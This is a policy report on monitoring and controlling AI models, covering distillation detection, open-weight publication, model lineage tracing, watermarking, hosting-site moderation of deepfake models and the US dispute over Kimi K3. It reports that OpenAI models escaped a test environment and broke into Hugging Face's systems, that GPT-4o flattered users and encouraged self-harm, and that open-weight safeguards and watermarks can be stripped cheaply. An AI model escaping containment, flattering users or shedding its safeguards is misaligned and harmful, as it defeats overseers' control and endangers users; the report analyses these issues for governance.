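A developer can see what its customers ask, which neither a chip maker nor a cloud company usually can. How much it can report depends on how long it keeps the data. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of customer data so that it could study jailbreaks. Anthropic acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers". A law firm or a hospital has good reasons not to want a month of its requests on another company's servers.

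In its offer after the shutdown, Anthropic promised to tell government agencies quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share its threat reports with them before publication. These are promises from one company. Many people also use developers' models through other firms' products, so a developer may report an account without identifying the person behind it.

Of all customer behavior, developers have the strongest reason to look for distillation, because it copies their product. A rival with 1,000 accounts, each sending 1,000 requests a day, would collect 30 million questions and answers in a month. No single account would stand out, since an ordinary business might send that many requests. The developer would have to notice what the accounts share, such as a payment source, similar wording in their prompts or unusually many requests for step-by-step reasoning.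 Companies testing their own products also send thousands of similar questions, so the developer will suspect some innocent customers.

Only the developer has the records to make this connection, so officials depend on companies that may have a commercial motive to accuse a competitor. Officials would need to see the account data before acting on a report. The June letter may itself have been related to copying. Hoefer mentions reporting that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distill it, but the reporting had a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with the company.

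A developer that catches a rival distilling its model can close the accounts and help officials identify who paid for them, but it cannot take back the answers the rival has already collected. The rival trains its own model on those answers and holds the new weights, which it may keep, sell or publish.

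## What stops being visible when weights are published

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of its usefulness to officials, because people can download the weights and run the model on their own machines without sending any requests through the developer's systems.

Two documents describe the losses in detail. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) surveys 16 unsolved technical problems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) adapts ordinary safety procedures to published models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, wrote it with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models. Z.AI publishes weights itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate the drawbacks.

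### Before and after publication

| | While the developer holds the weights | After publication | Who loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accounts | The developer has an account for each direct customer and can close it | Nobody needs an account with the developer | Both, though the state can ask any company that runs the model for others |
| Prompts and outputs | They pass through the developer's servers, which may store them | They stay on whatever machine runs the model | Both, though the state can seize a suspect's computer |
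| Filters outside the model | The developer applies them to every request | Whoever runs the model can leave them off | The developer; the state can no longer impose them through one company |
| Updates | The developer changes the model for everyone at once | Each user decides whether to install a new version | Mainly the developer |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off, and the state can order it to | The developer can delete only its own copies | Both, permanently |
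| Payment records | The developer bills its customers | The download is usually free | Both, though a user who rents chips still pays a cloud company |

The developer loses all six directly, and the state loses them because it was relying on the developer. The state keeps some powers the developer never had, such as subpoenaing a cloud company or searching a house. These powers work well for investigating a known suspect but poorly for finding one.

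A developer that publishes a model's weights can still sell access to the model. Mistral, a French developer, does both with its newest model, so it has accounts and billing records for its paying customers. Those records now cover an unknown fraction of the model's users.

Some filters remain available after publication. Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia publish separate models that screen requests and answers, and a company that builds a product on open weights can run one of these alongside the main model. Tse and colleagues think these filters still prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated users. Safeguards that the developer trained into the model come with the weights, but people who have the weights can remove those safeguards and share the altered copy.

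### Why publication is irreversible

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models: GPT-4o, which is closed, and gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face when Casper and colleagues wrote. If OpenAI had found a serious flaw, it could have stopped offering the file, but people would still have had their copies and could have shared them.

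A developer can publish a model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. A corrected version helps only the people who install it. When many products are built on the same open model, its flaws can appear in all of them, and no company can fix every product at once.

A state cannot reverse the publication of model weights. The US government lifted its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 after 19 days, but no order could have recalled the weights if Anthropic had published them. Officials can more safely act on incomplete evidence when they can reverse the decision. Irreversibility is the main argument for restricting publication, though critics dispute it on several grounds.

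A developer can give officials time to test a model before it publishes the weights. Mistral previewed its one-trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 on October 6, 2026, and planned about three weeks of testing with developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities before publishing the weights (Franzen 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). The weights appeared on Hugging Face late that month (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

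Mistral kept training the model during the preview. Mistral reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28% to 41%. Unless the authorities also received the later versions, they tested a weaker model than the one the public got. A government that wants to rely on testing before release should insist on testing the final weights.

### How much memory a model needs

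The loss of visibility is smaller for large models, because most people cannot run them alone. A computer normally has to hold a model's weights in fast memory while it runs, and the amount follows from a short formula:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

The parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers often store each one in 16 or 8 bits. Users can round them to 4 bits, which saves memory but makes the model somewhat less capable.

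| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | Hardware that holds it at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer (Meta) | 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | One consumer graphics card with 24 GB |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 billion | 1,350 GB | 675 GB | 338 GB | One server with eight H100s (640 GB) |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | One server with eight H100s, narrowly |
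| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Three servers with eight H100s each |

Mistral's instructions for Large 3 fit the formula. The company offers a compressed version that runs on one server with eight H100s. The model's 8-bit version would take 675 GB of memory, slightly more than that server has, and for it Mistral recommends eight H200s, which have more memory.

The total number of parameters matters here, even though many large models use only some of them at a time. Mistral Large 4 has 49 billion active parameters, which would take up about 25 GB at 4 bits each. But the active set changes as the model runs, so all the parameters normally have to be loaded in memory. According to Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, the active parameters determine the speed and the total determines how many chips a customer needs.

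A working model also needs some memory beyond its weights, and more for longer texts. *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, a guide from University of Virginia Research Computing, gives figures for a 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The model's weights take 16.2 GB, 20% above the formula's result. Processing about 4,000 tokens of text brings the total to 17.6 GB, and processing 32,000 tokens brings it to 27.4 GB, too much for a 24 GB card.

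With the same 20% allowance, Muse Glimmer would need 18 GB. This is consistent with Meta's figure of under 20 GB, reported in the Chinese news article *小扎高调开战闭源AI* (智东西, 2026). Meta released the model in August 2026 and says it can run offline on a single 24 GB card. Someone who uses it this way leaves no account, request log or payment with any AI company. The download may be the only outside record.

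With that allowance, Mistral Large 4 would take 600 GB, leaving 40 GB of an eight-H100 server for users' text. The H100s alone would cost about $200,000, at roughly $25,000 each, but a person could rent them for perhaps $16 an hour, at $2 per chip. The cloud company would then have an account and a payment record, but it might not know which model the customer was running. Eight H100s amount to about 127,000 TPP, around 1% of the threshold in the American rule on remote access, so that rule would give the company no reason to check.

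### Which models still need a company

For now, most people who use an open model with a trillion parameters depend on a company that owns the hardware, though large businesses, universities, governments and well-funded criminals do not. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced groups to account for most misuse of the largest open models. People can run models of around 30 billion parameters without such a company once they have downloaded them.

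Small models improve quickly, so abilities move from large open models to ones that people can run at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run open models that matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open models of any size had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Together, these figures suggest that a new ability reaches large open models after about four months and a gaming card after 6 to 12. A state that supervises the companies running large open models would have roughly two to eight months before people could get the same ability at home.

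That estimate is rough, because the two studies used different measures and periods. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the real delay may be longer. The delay may be shorter for some dangerous skills than for general ability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks, in which gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model at the time. At 4 bits, the weights of gpt-oss-120b take about 60 GB, which fits on one H100.

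The memory limit may also be loosening. *Edge0-145B, el software que mueve 145.000 millones en un portátil* (Maldonado, 2026) reports that a model with 145 billion parameters runs on a laptop with a peak of 29 GB of memory. The formula gives about 73 GB at 4 bits. To use only 29 GB, the software must either store the parameters in far fewer bits or keep much of the model out of memory until it is needed. Either method usually reduces accuracy or speed somewhat, although the reported 80 tokens per second is faster than most people read.

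Large models are growing too. Mistral's went from 675 billion parameters to 1 trillion in less than a year. There will probably always be some open models that need a company's servers, but they will be the newest and largest, and a home computer will be able to run models with last year's abilities.

### Download counts and family trees

Some traces remain visible after publication. Download counts are the easiest to get, because hosting sites publish them, and they give a fair idea of which models are popular. Casper and colleagues used Hugging Face's counts to choose ten widely adopted model families for their review.

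A count of 3 million downloads does not mean 3 million users. A company may download the same file each time it starts a new server, which inflates the total. One person may download the file once and copy it to 500 machines. The count also leaves out copies downloaded from other sites and altered versions uploaded under another name. Most importantly, it does not show what people do with the model.

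A family tree of models shows which published model a newer one came from. Uploaders often state this, but they can leave it out. Researchers can also infer it from the weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the parent model's weights only a little, so the child remains much closer to its parent than to an unrelated model. Casper and colleagues cite work that reconstructed family trees from weights alone, as well as statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. These methods are designed to detect ancestry after fine-tuning.

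They work less well in several other cases:

- People can merge two or more models into one. Existing methods mostly assume a single parent.
- A model trained on another's answers has new weights, perhaps in a different arrangement, so comparing the numbers shows no link.
- Somebody who wants to hide a model's origin can alter it for that purpose, and researchers have done little to test the methods against such people.

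Scale is another obstacle. Comparing every pair among *n* models takes *n* × (*n* − 1) ÷ 2 comparisons, or about 2 million for 2,000 models. Casper and colleagues conclude that mapping a whole platform is not feasible with current methods, especially since thousands of new models may arrive each day.

An official usually has a narrower question, such as whether any of today's 2,000 uploads came from a particular dangerous model. Answering it takes 2,000 comparisons, each of which Casper and colleagues describe as inexpensive. If the test wrongly linked 1% of unrelated models to the dangerous one, it would produce about 20 false leads a day, which a small team could check. This seems to be the most practical use of lineage tracing for a state.

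The investigator still needs the suspect model's weights, which a product such as Cursor's Composer 2 would not provide because customers reached it only through the company's service. Newer methods that try to infer ancestry from a model's answers alone might help in such cases. Neither approach helps with a copy on a private computer that officials have not found.

### Fingerprints and watermarks

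A developer can also mark a model before publishing it, so that investigators can recognize a copy later. One method trains the model to give an unusual reply to a secret question. An investigator who suspects that a product contains the model can check for this mark, often called a fingerprint, by asking the question through an ordinary chat window. The other method adds a faint pattern to the weights. The developer can detect it with a secret key, but only with access to the weights.

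Casper and colleagues describe one design for marking weights as significantly robust to attempts to remove the mark, but they report that marks remain vulnerable to distillation and to combinations of several kinds of modification. Researchers have no standard test for comparing how long marks last under realistic combinations, such as compression followed by fine-tuning. One method's reported survival rate is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on another method's tests.

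A watermark in a model's output is meant to show that a model wrote a text, even if nobody knows who was using it. In a common design, the software uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves each time the model writes one, and nudges the model toward the first half. Text written without the nudge should contain about 50% of such tokens. A detector with the key counts them and calculates

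*z* = (*G* − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2)

where *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number from the favored half, and *z* measures how far the count is from chance. If 130 of 200 tokens come from the favored half, *z* is 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high.

Text watermarking works for a closed model because the developer runs the software that nudges the model's word choices. Anyone who downloads the weights can generate text with software that doesn't add the watermark. Researchers have therefore tried to train the watermark into the weights, but evaluations suggest that current watermarks of this kind can become undetectable after common changes to the model, including fine-tuning, compression and merging.

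Fine-tuning can weaken a watermark without removing it. If it reduced the share of favored tokens from 65% to 54%, for example, the *z* score of a 200-token text would fall to 1.1, which about one in seven unmarked texts would match or beat. A detector would then need about 2,800 tokens to reach the original score. It might still catch a long report, but it would be useless on a social media post.

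Few developers report using any of these tools. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded language model families of 2025 and for several image and video generators commonly used for deepfakes, and found no mention of provenance methods. The developers may have used some without reporting them, but an unannounced mark does not help an investigator who does not know whom to ask.

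Tse and colleagues still recommend marking models because it makes anonymous misuse harder. This argument is fair, since many offenders are careless and marking costs little compared with training. But a missing mark does not clear anyone, and a false match can implicate the wrong person, so officials should treat a match as a lead that needs other evidence.

### What inspectors gain

Publishing weights also makes a model easier to inspect. Officials can download the weights and test them without asking the developer, whereas with a closed model they depend on what the developer agrees or is compelled to show. The developer can't quietly change the version officials are testing, and any other government or university can repeat the work.

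Publishing a model's weights lets outsiders check the developer's claims directly. This would help in disputes like the one over Fable 5, where Anthropic's defense rested on its own tests and outsiders cannot look inside the model to see what its safeguards missed.

Researchers with access to the weights can also do work that a chat window does not allow, such as studying which internal patterns produce an answer or measuring what a model could do after being modified. Tse and colleagues argue that testing a model through ordinary requests and answers gives only a minimum for what it might do in the worst case, so auditors need the weights to estimate the maximum. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier.

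Such access has practical limits. The weights do not reveal what data the developer trained on, and cryptographic proofs of how training went currently take far too much computation for large models. A university that wants to inspect Mistral Large 4 needs a server like the one described above. Outside researchers usually begin work after anyone can download the model, so many of their findings will come too late. Among the ten language model families in Casper and colleagues' review, only gpt-oss came with published tests of what malicious modification could achieve.

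Tests can also miss dangers. Zhang cites the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Outside scrutiny makes finding a problem more likely, and any developer can use the finding to improve its next model. For the published model, attackers as well as defenders get the finding, and defenders have to install the repair themselves.

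As supporters of openness argue, a state can learn more about the abilities of an open model than about those of a closed one. But knowing that a model can help with a crime does not reveal who is using it for one. A regulator that tests open models thoroughly will still have to get information about their use from companies that host, run or sell them.

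## Working with the sites that host model weights

Most people get open models from a hosting site, which stores the files and lets anyone download them. The site has a record of which account uploaded each model and some record of the downloads, and it can stop offering a file. An official who wants to slow the spread of a published model, or learn who published it, will usually start there.

### The main sites

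*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) lists 11 sites that distribute models their users upload. Nine were legally based in the United States. The list leaves out Chinese sites such as ModelScope.

| Site | Owner and home country | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Independent company, United States and France | More than 2 million models of every kind |
| GitHub | Microsoft, United States | Mainly software code, with some models |
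| Civitai | Independent company, United States | Image models that users have fine-tuned |
| ModelScope | Alibaba, China | Models of every kind, with many Chinese users |
| Ollama | Independent company, United States | A program for running models on one's own computer, with a library to download them from |

Hugging Face is the largest of these sites for general models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes its download history from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work for the company, which gave them better data than the public counts. They counted each user at most once a day, which removes much of the automatic traffic. Of about 1.88 million models, 2,875 accounted for 49.6% of all downloads, and more than a million had fewer than 200 downloads each and together made up 2.4%.

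A regulator worried about the most capable models could have a small team review every popular upload. This would not work for models made to abuse a particular person, because there are a great many and each has few users.

Even for a popular model, removing the developer's own page may not be enough to stop downloads. Three groups that convert other developers' models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. Their copies stay up unless the site removes them too.

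Many of the developers are Chinese. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in August 2026 that Chinese models made up 41% of its downloads over the past year (Stan 2026, *American models broke into Hugging Face*). Longpre and colleagues had put the Chinese share at 17.1% a year earlier. Some of the difference may come from the counting, since their figure credits downloads to whoever uploaded the file, including people who repackage Chinese models. An American or French order to Hugging Face could disrupt the distribution of Chinese models abroad, but their developers could still publish on ModelScope.

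### What a host can do

The main sites already use most of the measures open to a host, though often in a weak form.

| Measure | Current practice | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verify uploaders | Hugging Face and Civitai require an account; Chinese law requires real-name registration | Outside China, people can usually register under a false name |
| Gate downloads | Hugging Face lets developers ask for contact details or approve each person | Developers decide whether to use it |
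| Scan files | Hugging Face checks for malware; Civitai checks sample images | Neither check shows what a model can generate |
| Label models | Hugging Face marks some as "Not For All Audiences" | Many such models have no label |
| Remove models | Hugging Face, GitHub, Civitai and ModelScope all have content rules | Removal often waits for a complaint |
| Preserve logs | Sites keep logs for security and billing | A site may delete them before an investigator asks |
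| Answer legal requests | Hugging Face and GitHub publish takedown requests | A site in another country may refuse |

Gating comes closest to a customer check, but developers seldom use it. In 2025, gated models made up 3.6% of downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models. Two-thirds of those downloads required people only to accept conditions, so 1.2% of downloads in the sample involved sharing contact details. Hugging Face used a stricter gate for Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, admitting only people whose email addresses were on a list Meta supplied. But sites did not verify the details people gave them, so Gorwa and Veale suggest that such gates may be "friction theatre".

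Verifying users' identities would give investigators a list of people who had downloaded a dangerous model, but the list would also attract thieves. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face examined more than 17,000 logged events to work out what had happened. A similar breach would be much worse if the site also held millions of identity documents.

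Hosts also have to decide which models to remove. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned a language model on posts from a hateful board on 4chan, an anonymous forum. He had the model post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy for such a case. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, first proposed keeping the model up but adding warnings and removing the feature that let visitors try it on the site. The staff then blocked it because they could find no license or access restriction that would limit it to research.

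Governments may want a model removed for reasons unrelated to safety, and a procedure for quickly removing dangerous models would work just as quickly for censorship. GitHub received a Chinese request in 2021 to remove software that imitated Xi Jinping's voice, and apparently declined to remove it worldwide. In 2023, Hugging Face removed a model that generated singing in Xi's voice, citing a ban on political use in the underlying software's license. The company later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal, and Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether officials were behind it.

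### What the law requires of hosts

The EU's Digital Services Act requires every hosting service to let people report illegal content. A host that learns of a specific illegal item and doesn't remove it quickly can become liable, but hosts don't have to investigate every upload. The heaviest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably much smaller. They also found no clear role for hosts in the AI Act, although market regulators have general powers to order takedowns.

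These laws are harder to apply to a model than to a picture. A moderator can judge a picture by looking at it, but an image generator may be able to produce an illegal picture among millions of harmless ones. A host could judge a model by what its uploader intended, what people have done with it or what it might do. Intent is the easiest to judge, because the title and description often reveal it. The last and broadest standard would require the host to test each model, and it could rule out almost any capable image generator.

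British law treats data that someone can convert into an indecent image of a child much like the image itself, and Gorwa and Veale think some generative models would qualify. Since March 2025, the Online Safety Act has also required sites that host user uploads and have ties to the UK to assess the risk of illegal content and remove it when they learn of it. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Civitai blocked British visitors in July 2025, but its files remained available to everyone else.

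American law generally protects hosts from liability for what users upload, with exceptions that include federal crimes and copyright. A host stays protected from copyright claims by acting promptly on valid notices, so it has a reason to remove material before checking the claim. In 2020, GitHub took down youtube-dl, a program for saving online videos, after a notice from the recording industry. It restored the program after taking legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers.

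Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. A file of weights is not obviously an image, so a victim may be able to get pictures removed but not the model that made them. US authorities can require a host to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they obtain a subpoena or court order. None of these EU, British or American laws requires hosts to verify who uploads a model.

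### Civitai's models of real people

The best evidence on removal comes from image models, because Civitai hosted tens of thousands of models of real people before banning them. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site, with 14.9 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024, or about 430 each. Some depicted people with only a few thousand Instagram followers. Making such a model could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. The uploads came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had posted 975 models.

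The researchers also labeled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two image model families. About 18% of those on Civitai depicted real people, compared with 4% on Hugging Face. Across both sites, 96% of the models of real people depicted women. Hugging Face's rules forbade content that depicted people without their consent. Civitai banned suggestive pictures of real people but allowed models that could make them, as long as the sample pictures were decent. The rules probably explain only part of the gap, because Civitai also attracts more people who make images as a hobby.

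In May 2025, Civitai banned models made to recreate real people, partly under pressure from payment companies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that users then organized to archive more than 5,000 of the models and upload them to Hugging Face. The uploads broke Hugging Face's rules, yet some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The group archived about a seventh of the number of models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted, though individuals may have saved many others.

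### Where the removed models went

*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) followed image models across eight sites and found 23,947 that uploaders openly advertised for purposes that at least one site's rules prohibit or restrict. Civitai tightened its content rules on April 23, 2025, shortly before the ban on real people. The next day, many of these models appeared on an archive site that publishes no content rules. They made up 79% of the models in the study that the archive added that month. New uploads of such models to Civitai fell only from 451 in April to 446 in May.

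The study's broadest figures overstate the problem. The study reports that 41% of the models were copies from other sites, but most of these were on the archive, which holds only copies. On the other seven sites, 1,442 of 15,629 models, or 9%, were labeled as copies. The study also counts sexualized poses as a harmful category because some sites restrict them, although Civitai and Hugging Face do not. Many of the models therefore broke no rule on the site that hosted them.

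Removal can fail. Civitai had banned 997 of the archive's 8,318 models, but people could still get them there. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found a higher proportion of deleted models on a 4chan board where users request fake sexual images of real people. Over 41 days in early 2026, nearly all the explicit models shared there came through a single archive, and the original host had deleted 63% of them at least once. This doesn't mean that 63% of deletions fail, because users had most reason to link to the archive for models they couldn't find elsewhere. But someone who knows where to ask can find many of the deleted models.

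The archive that Wang and colleagues studied mostly provides links, and it relies on Hugging Face, a mainstream host, to store many of the files. The researchers traced 3,820 model files to 942 collections on Hugging Face, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the collections had no description or an empty one, which made them hard for moderators and users to notice. Two collections held the same 9,982 files, judging by the file names.

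Hugging Face could therefore do much more about these copies by suspending a few hundred accounts. Wang and colleagues also recommend that sites share hashes of the models they remove, so that other sites can recognize identical files. Changing a file slightly would defeat the match, and the host would then need lineage tests, but people who upload thousands of files at a time may not bother to change them.

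Some sharing moves to places where no host can intervene. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found a brief rise in the sharing of models and related tools on 4chan two months after Civitai's ban, and suggests the ban may have pushed sharing there. In one exchange that September, a user said a well-regarded maker of such models shared them only by torrent "because he is American". Torrents let people copy files directly from each other's computers. This is one anonymous remark, but it suggests legal risk can drive someone off public sites without stopping their work.

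Removal still matters for casual users, because Civitai had made these models easy to find, with search, sample pictures and download counts, and most people won't look for a torrent. None of these studies compares total downloads before and after the ban, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Removing models of particular people offers less protection to private individuals, who were 56% of the targets in the images and videos Cui and colleagues identified. Newer tools can make a fake from a single photograph of someone, without a model of that person. Hosts are unlikely to remove the general models behind these tools because those models have many legitimate uses.

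### The LLaMA leak

Meta lost control of the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models, without publishing them on any site. In February 2023, it announced the models and gave the weights to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, someone posted a torrent of them on 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to hosting sites, including Hugging Face and GitHub, but the torrent had no central host to send one to. By mid-March, programmers had the smallest version running on laptops. That July, Meta offered the successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its license.

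Meta knew whom it had approved, but after one leak it could no longer use that list to control access. Gated access might deter leaks better if each recipient's copy carried a different mark, although altering the weights can damage such marks.

The size of today's models offers little protection against this kind of sharing. LLaMA's largest version had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at 16 bits each, which takes about three hours to download at 100 megabits per second. At the same speed, the 4-bit version of Kimi K3 would take about 31 hours. Even people who can't run the model can keep a copy and pass it on.

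### Model cards and licenses

Developers also attach documents to a model to try to influence people who have already downloaded it. A model card describes the model and its limitations, a license sets legal conditions, and an acceptable use policy lists forbidden uses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card, but only 376 included safety-related fields and only 106 had a use policy. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation.

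The researchers doubt that most use policies would hold up in court:

- American courts are often skeptical of terms that a site merely links to, because the user may never have seen or accepted them.
- Some policies are nowhere in the documents. Alibaba published one for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but neither the cards nor the licenses mention it.
- About 61% of the models came with permissive open-source licenses, which grant broad rights to use the model and so conflict with a list of forbidden uses.
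- These licenses rest on copyright, which may not protect weights because no human wrote them.

Even a valid use policy has little effect if the developer cannot identify who breaks it. Chae and colleagues propose standard safety cards, standard use policies, and licenses written for open-weight models that incorporate those policies. These changes would make the terms clearer and easier to enforce against a company that sells a product built on the model, but they would not help a developer find an anonymous user. The company can be identified and has assets.

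Licenses can also give a host a reason to remove altered versions of a model, and Hugging Face's rules allow this. The host then has to interpret many licenses, some with vague terms. Gorwa and Veale call licenses enforced this way "more expensive, less consistent, and more narrowly applicable forms of content moderation".

Tse and colleagues report that TC260, a Chinese national standards body, recommends that developers and open-source communities agree on clearer rules for disclosing risks and prohibiting uses. A host could enforce one such rule with little effort by refusing to feature a popular model until its model card reported the results of safety tests. Because downloads are concentrated in a small share of models, this would cover much of what people use while exempting more than a million obscure models.

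## Restricting who may publish or use an open-weight model

Licenses and model cards depend on people choosing to follow them, but a state can also use compulsion. It can require approval before a developer publishes weights, stop companies from hosting or using them, refuse to buy products built on them, or cut the developer off from its suppliers. The United States considered all of these in the second half of 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.

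### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), independent rankings placed it first, second or third, depending on the test. Moonshot said that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models".

By July 20, officials were discussing how to steer American companies away from Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings as options. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes two stronger measures reportedly under consideration, which are adding Moonshot to the Entity List and issuing an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

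Officials who favored action presented it as a response to theft. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of "large scale distillation against U.S. models". A White House official said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP" and said sanctions were on the table. A year earlier, Kratsios had opposed export controls on open weights and wanted America to export the best open models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

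Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't think distillation could explain K3's performance. He objected to open weights in general, calling them "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) replies that customers will keep paying for the best closed models if they are worth the price. It finds the trade argument, that China gives models away as part of an aggressive export strategy, more plausible.

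The industry answered on July 24 with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The 25 original signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral, and more than 200 others joined later, among them Google, Amazon and OpenAI. The signatories argued that open weights spread access to AI, keep markets competitive and free customers from dependence on a single provider. They conceded that modified versions "are difficult to trace or reverse", but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'. They wanted officials to distinguish distillation as a common training technique from its use for unlawful copying. Many of the signatories gain from open models, since Nvidia sells the chips that run them and cloud companies rent out the servers.

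The claim about defenders has some recent support. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, the safety filters on closed models blocked the work because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

The options differ in whom they bind:

| Option | Whom it binds | How officials would notice a breach | Whom it misses | Status in mid-November 2026 |
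|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test or license before publication | Developers within the state's reach | The weights appear online | Foreign developers; people who modify the model later | A federal review exists, with unpublished terms |
| Ban on hosting | American hosting sites and cloud companies | Searches of public sites; cloud records | Foreign hosts, torrents, existing copies | Reportedly considered |
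| Ban on use by companies | American businesses | Disclosures, staff, inspections | Individuals, criminals, foreign users | Not adopted; a disclosure rule under discussion |
| Exclusion from government purchasing | Agencies and their suppliers | Contractors' declarations and audits | Companies that don't sell to the government | Law covers DeepSeek at the Pentagon; wider bills pending |
| Blacklisting the developer | Its suppliers | Export records | Anyone who already has the weights | A panel approved listings in June, but the administration held off |

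### Testing before publication

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some people accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published in late July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has. Published weights are irrelevant to this fear, since the most dangerous model might be given secretly to an army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may make this worse, because nobody can monitor their use or withdraw them. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them would not help, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

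He asked instead for tighter chip controls, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei and the signatories both oppose a ban, but they disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, a model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. The signatories' best example is from cybersecurity, so each side could be right about a different field. A single rule for all open models would then be wrong for one of those fields, which is a good reason to test each danger separately.

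The same test would not affect open and closed developers equally. A closed developer whose model fails can add filters and try again. Anyone who runs an open model can leave the filters off and cheaply remove safeguards trained into the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment that compromised such safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A useful test must therefore examine an open model with its safeguards removed, and a model that fails may have no version that is safe to publish.

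Amodei hopes that new training methods will change this. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes releasing models in tiers, with openness depending on risk assessment and demonstrated safety. This would give a developer whose model failed the strictest test an option between full publication and none.

The United States already has something like pre-release licensing. The June executive order made federal review voluntary, but by October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing a "de facto" licensing system. The administration had not released the system's framework, and it was unclear which models the system covered. A developer planning to publish weights especially needs to know, because it can't recall them if it has made a mistake.

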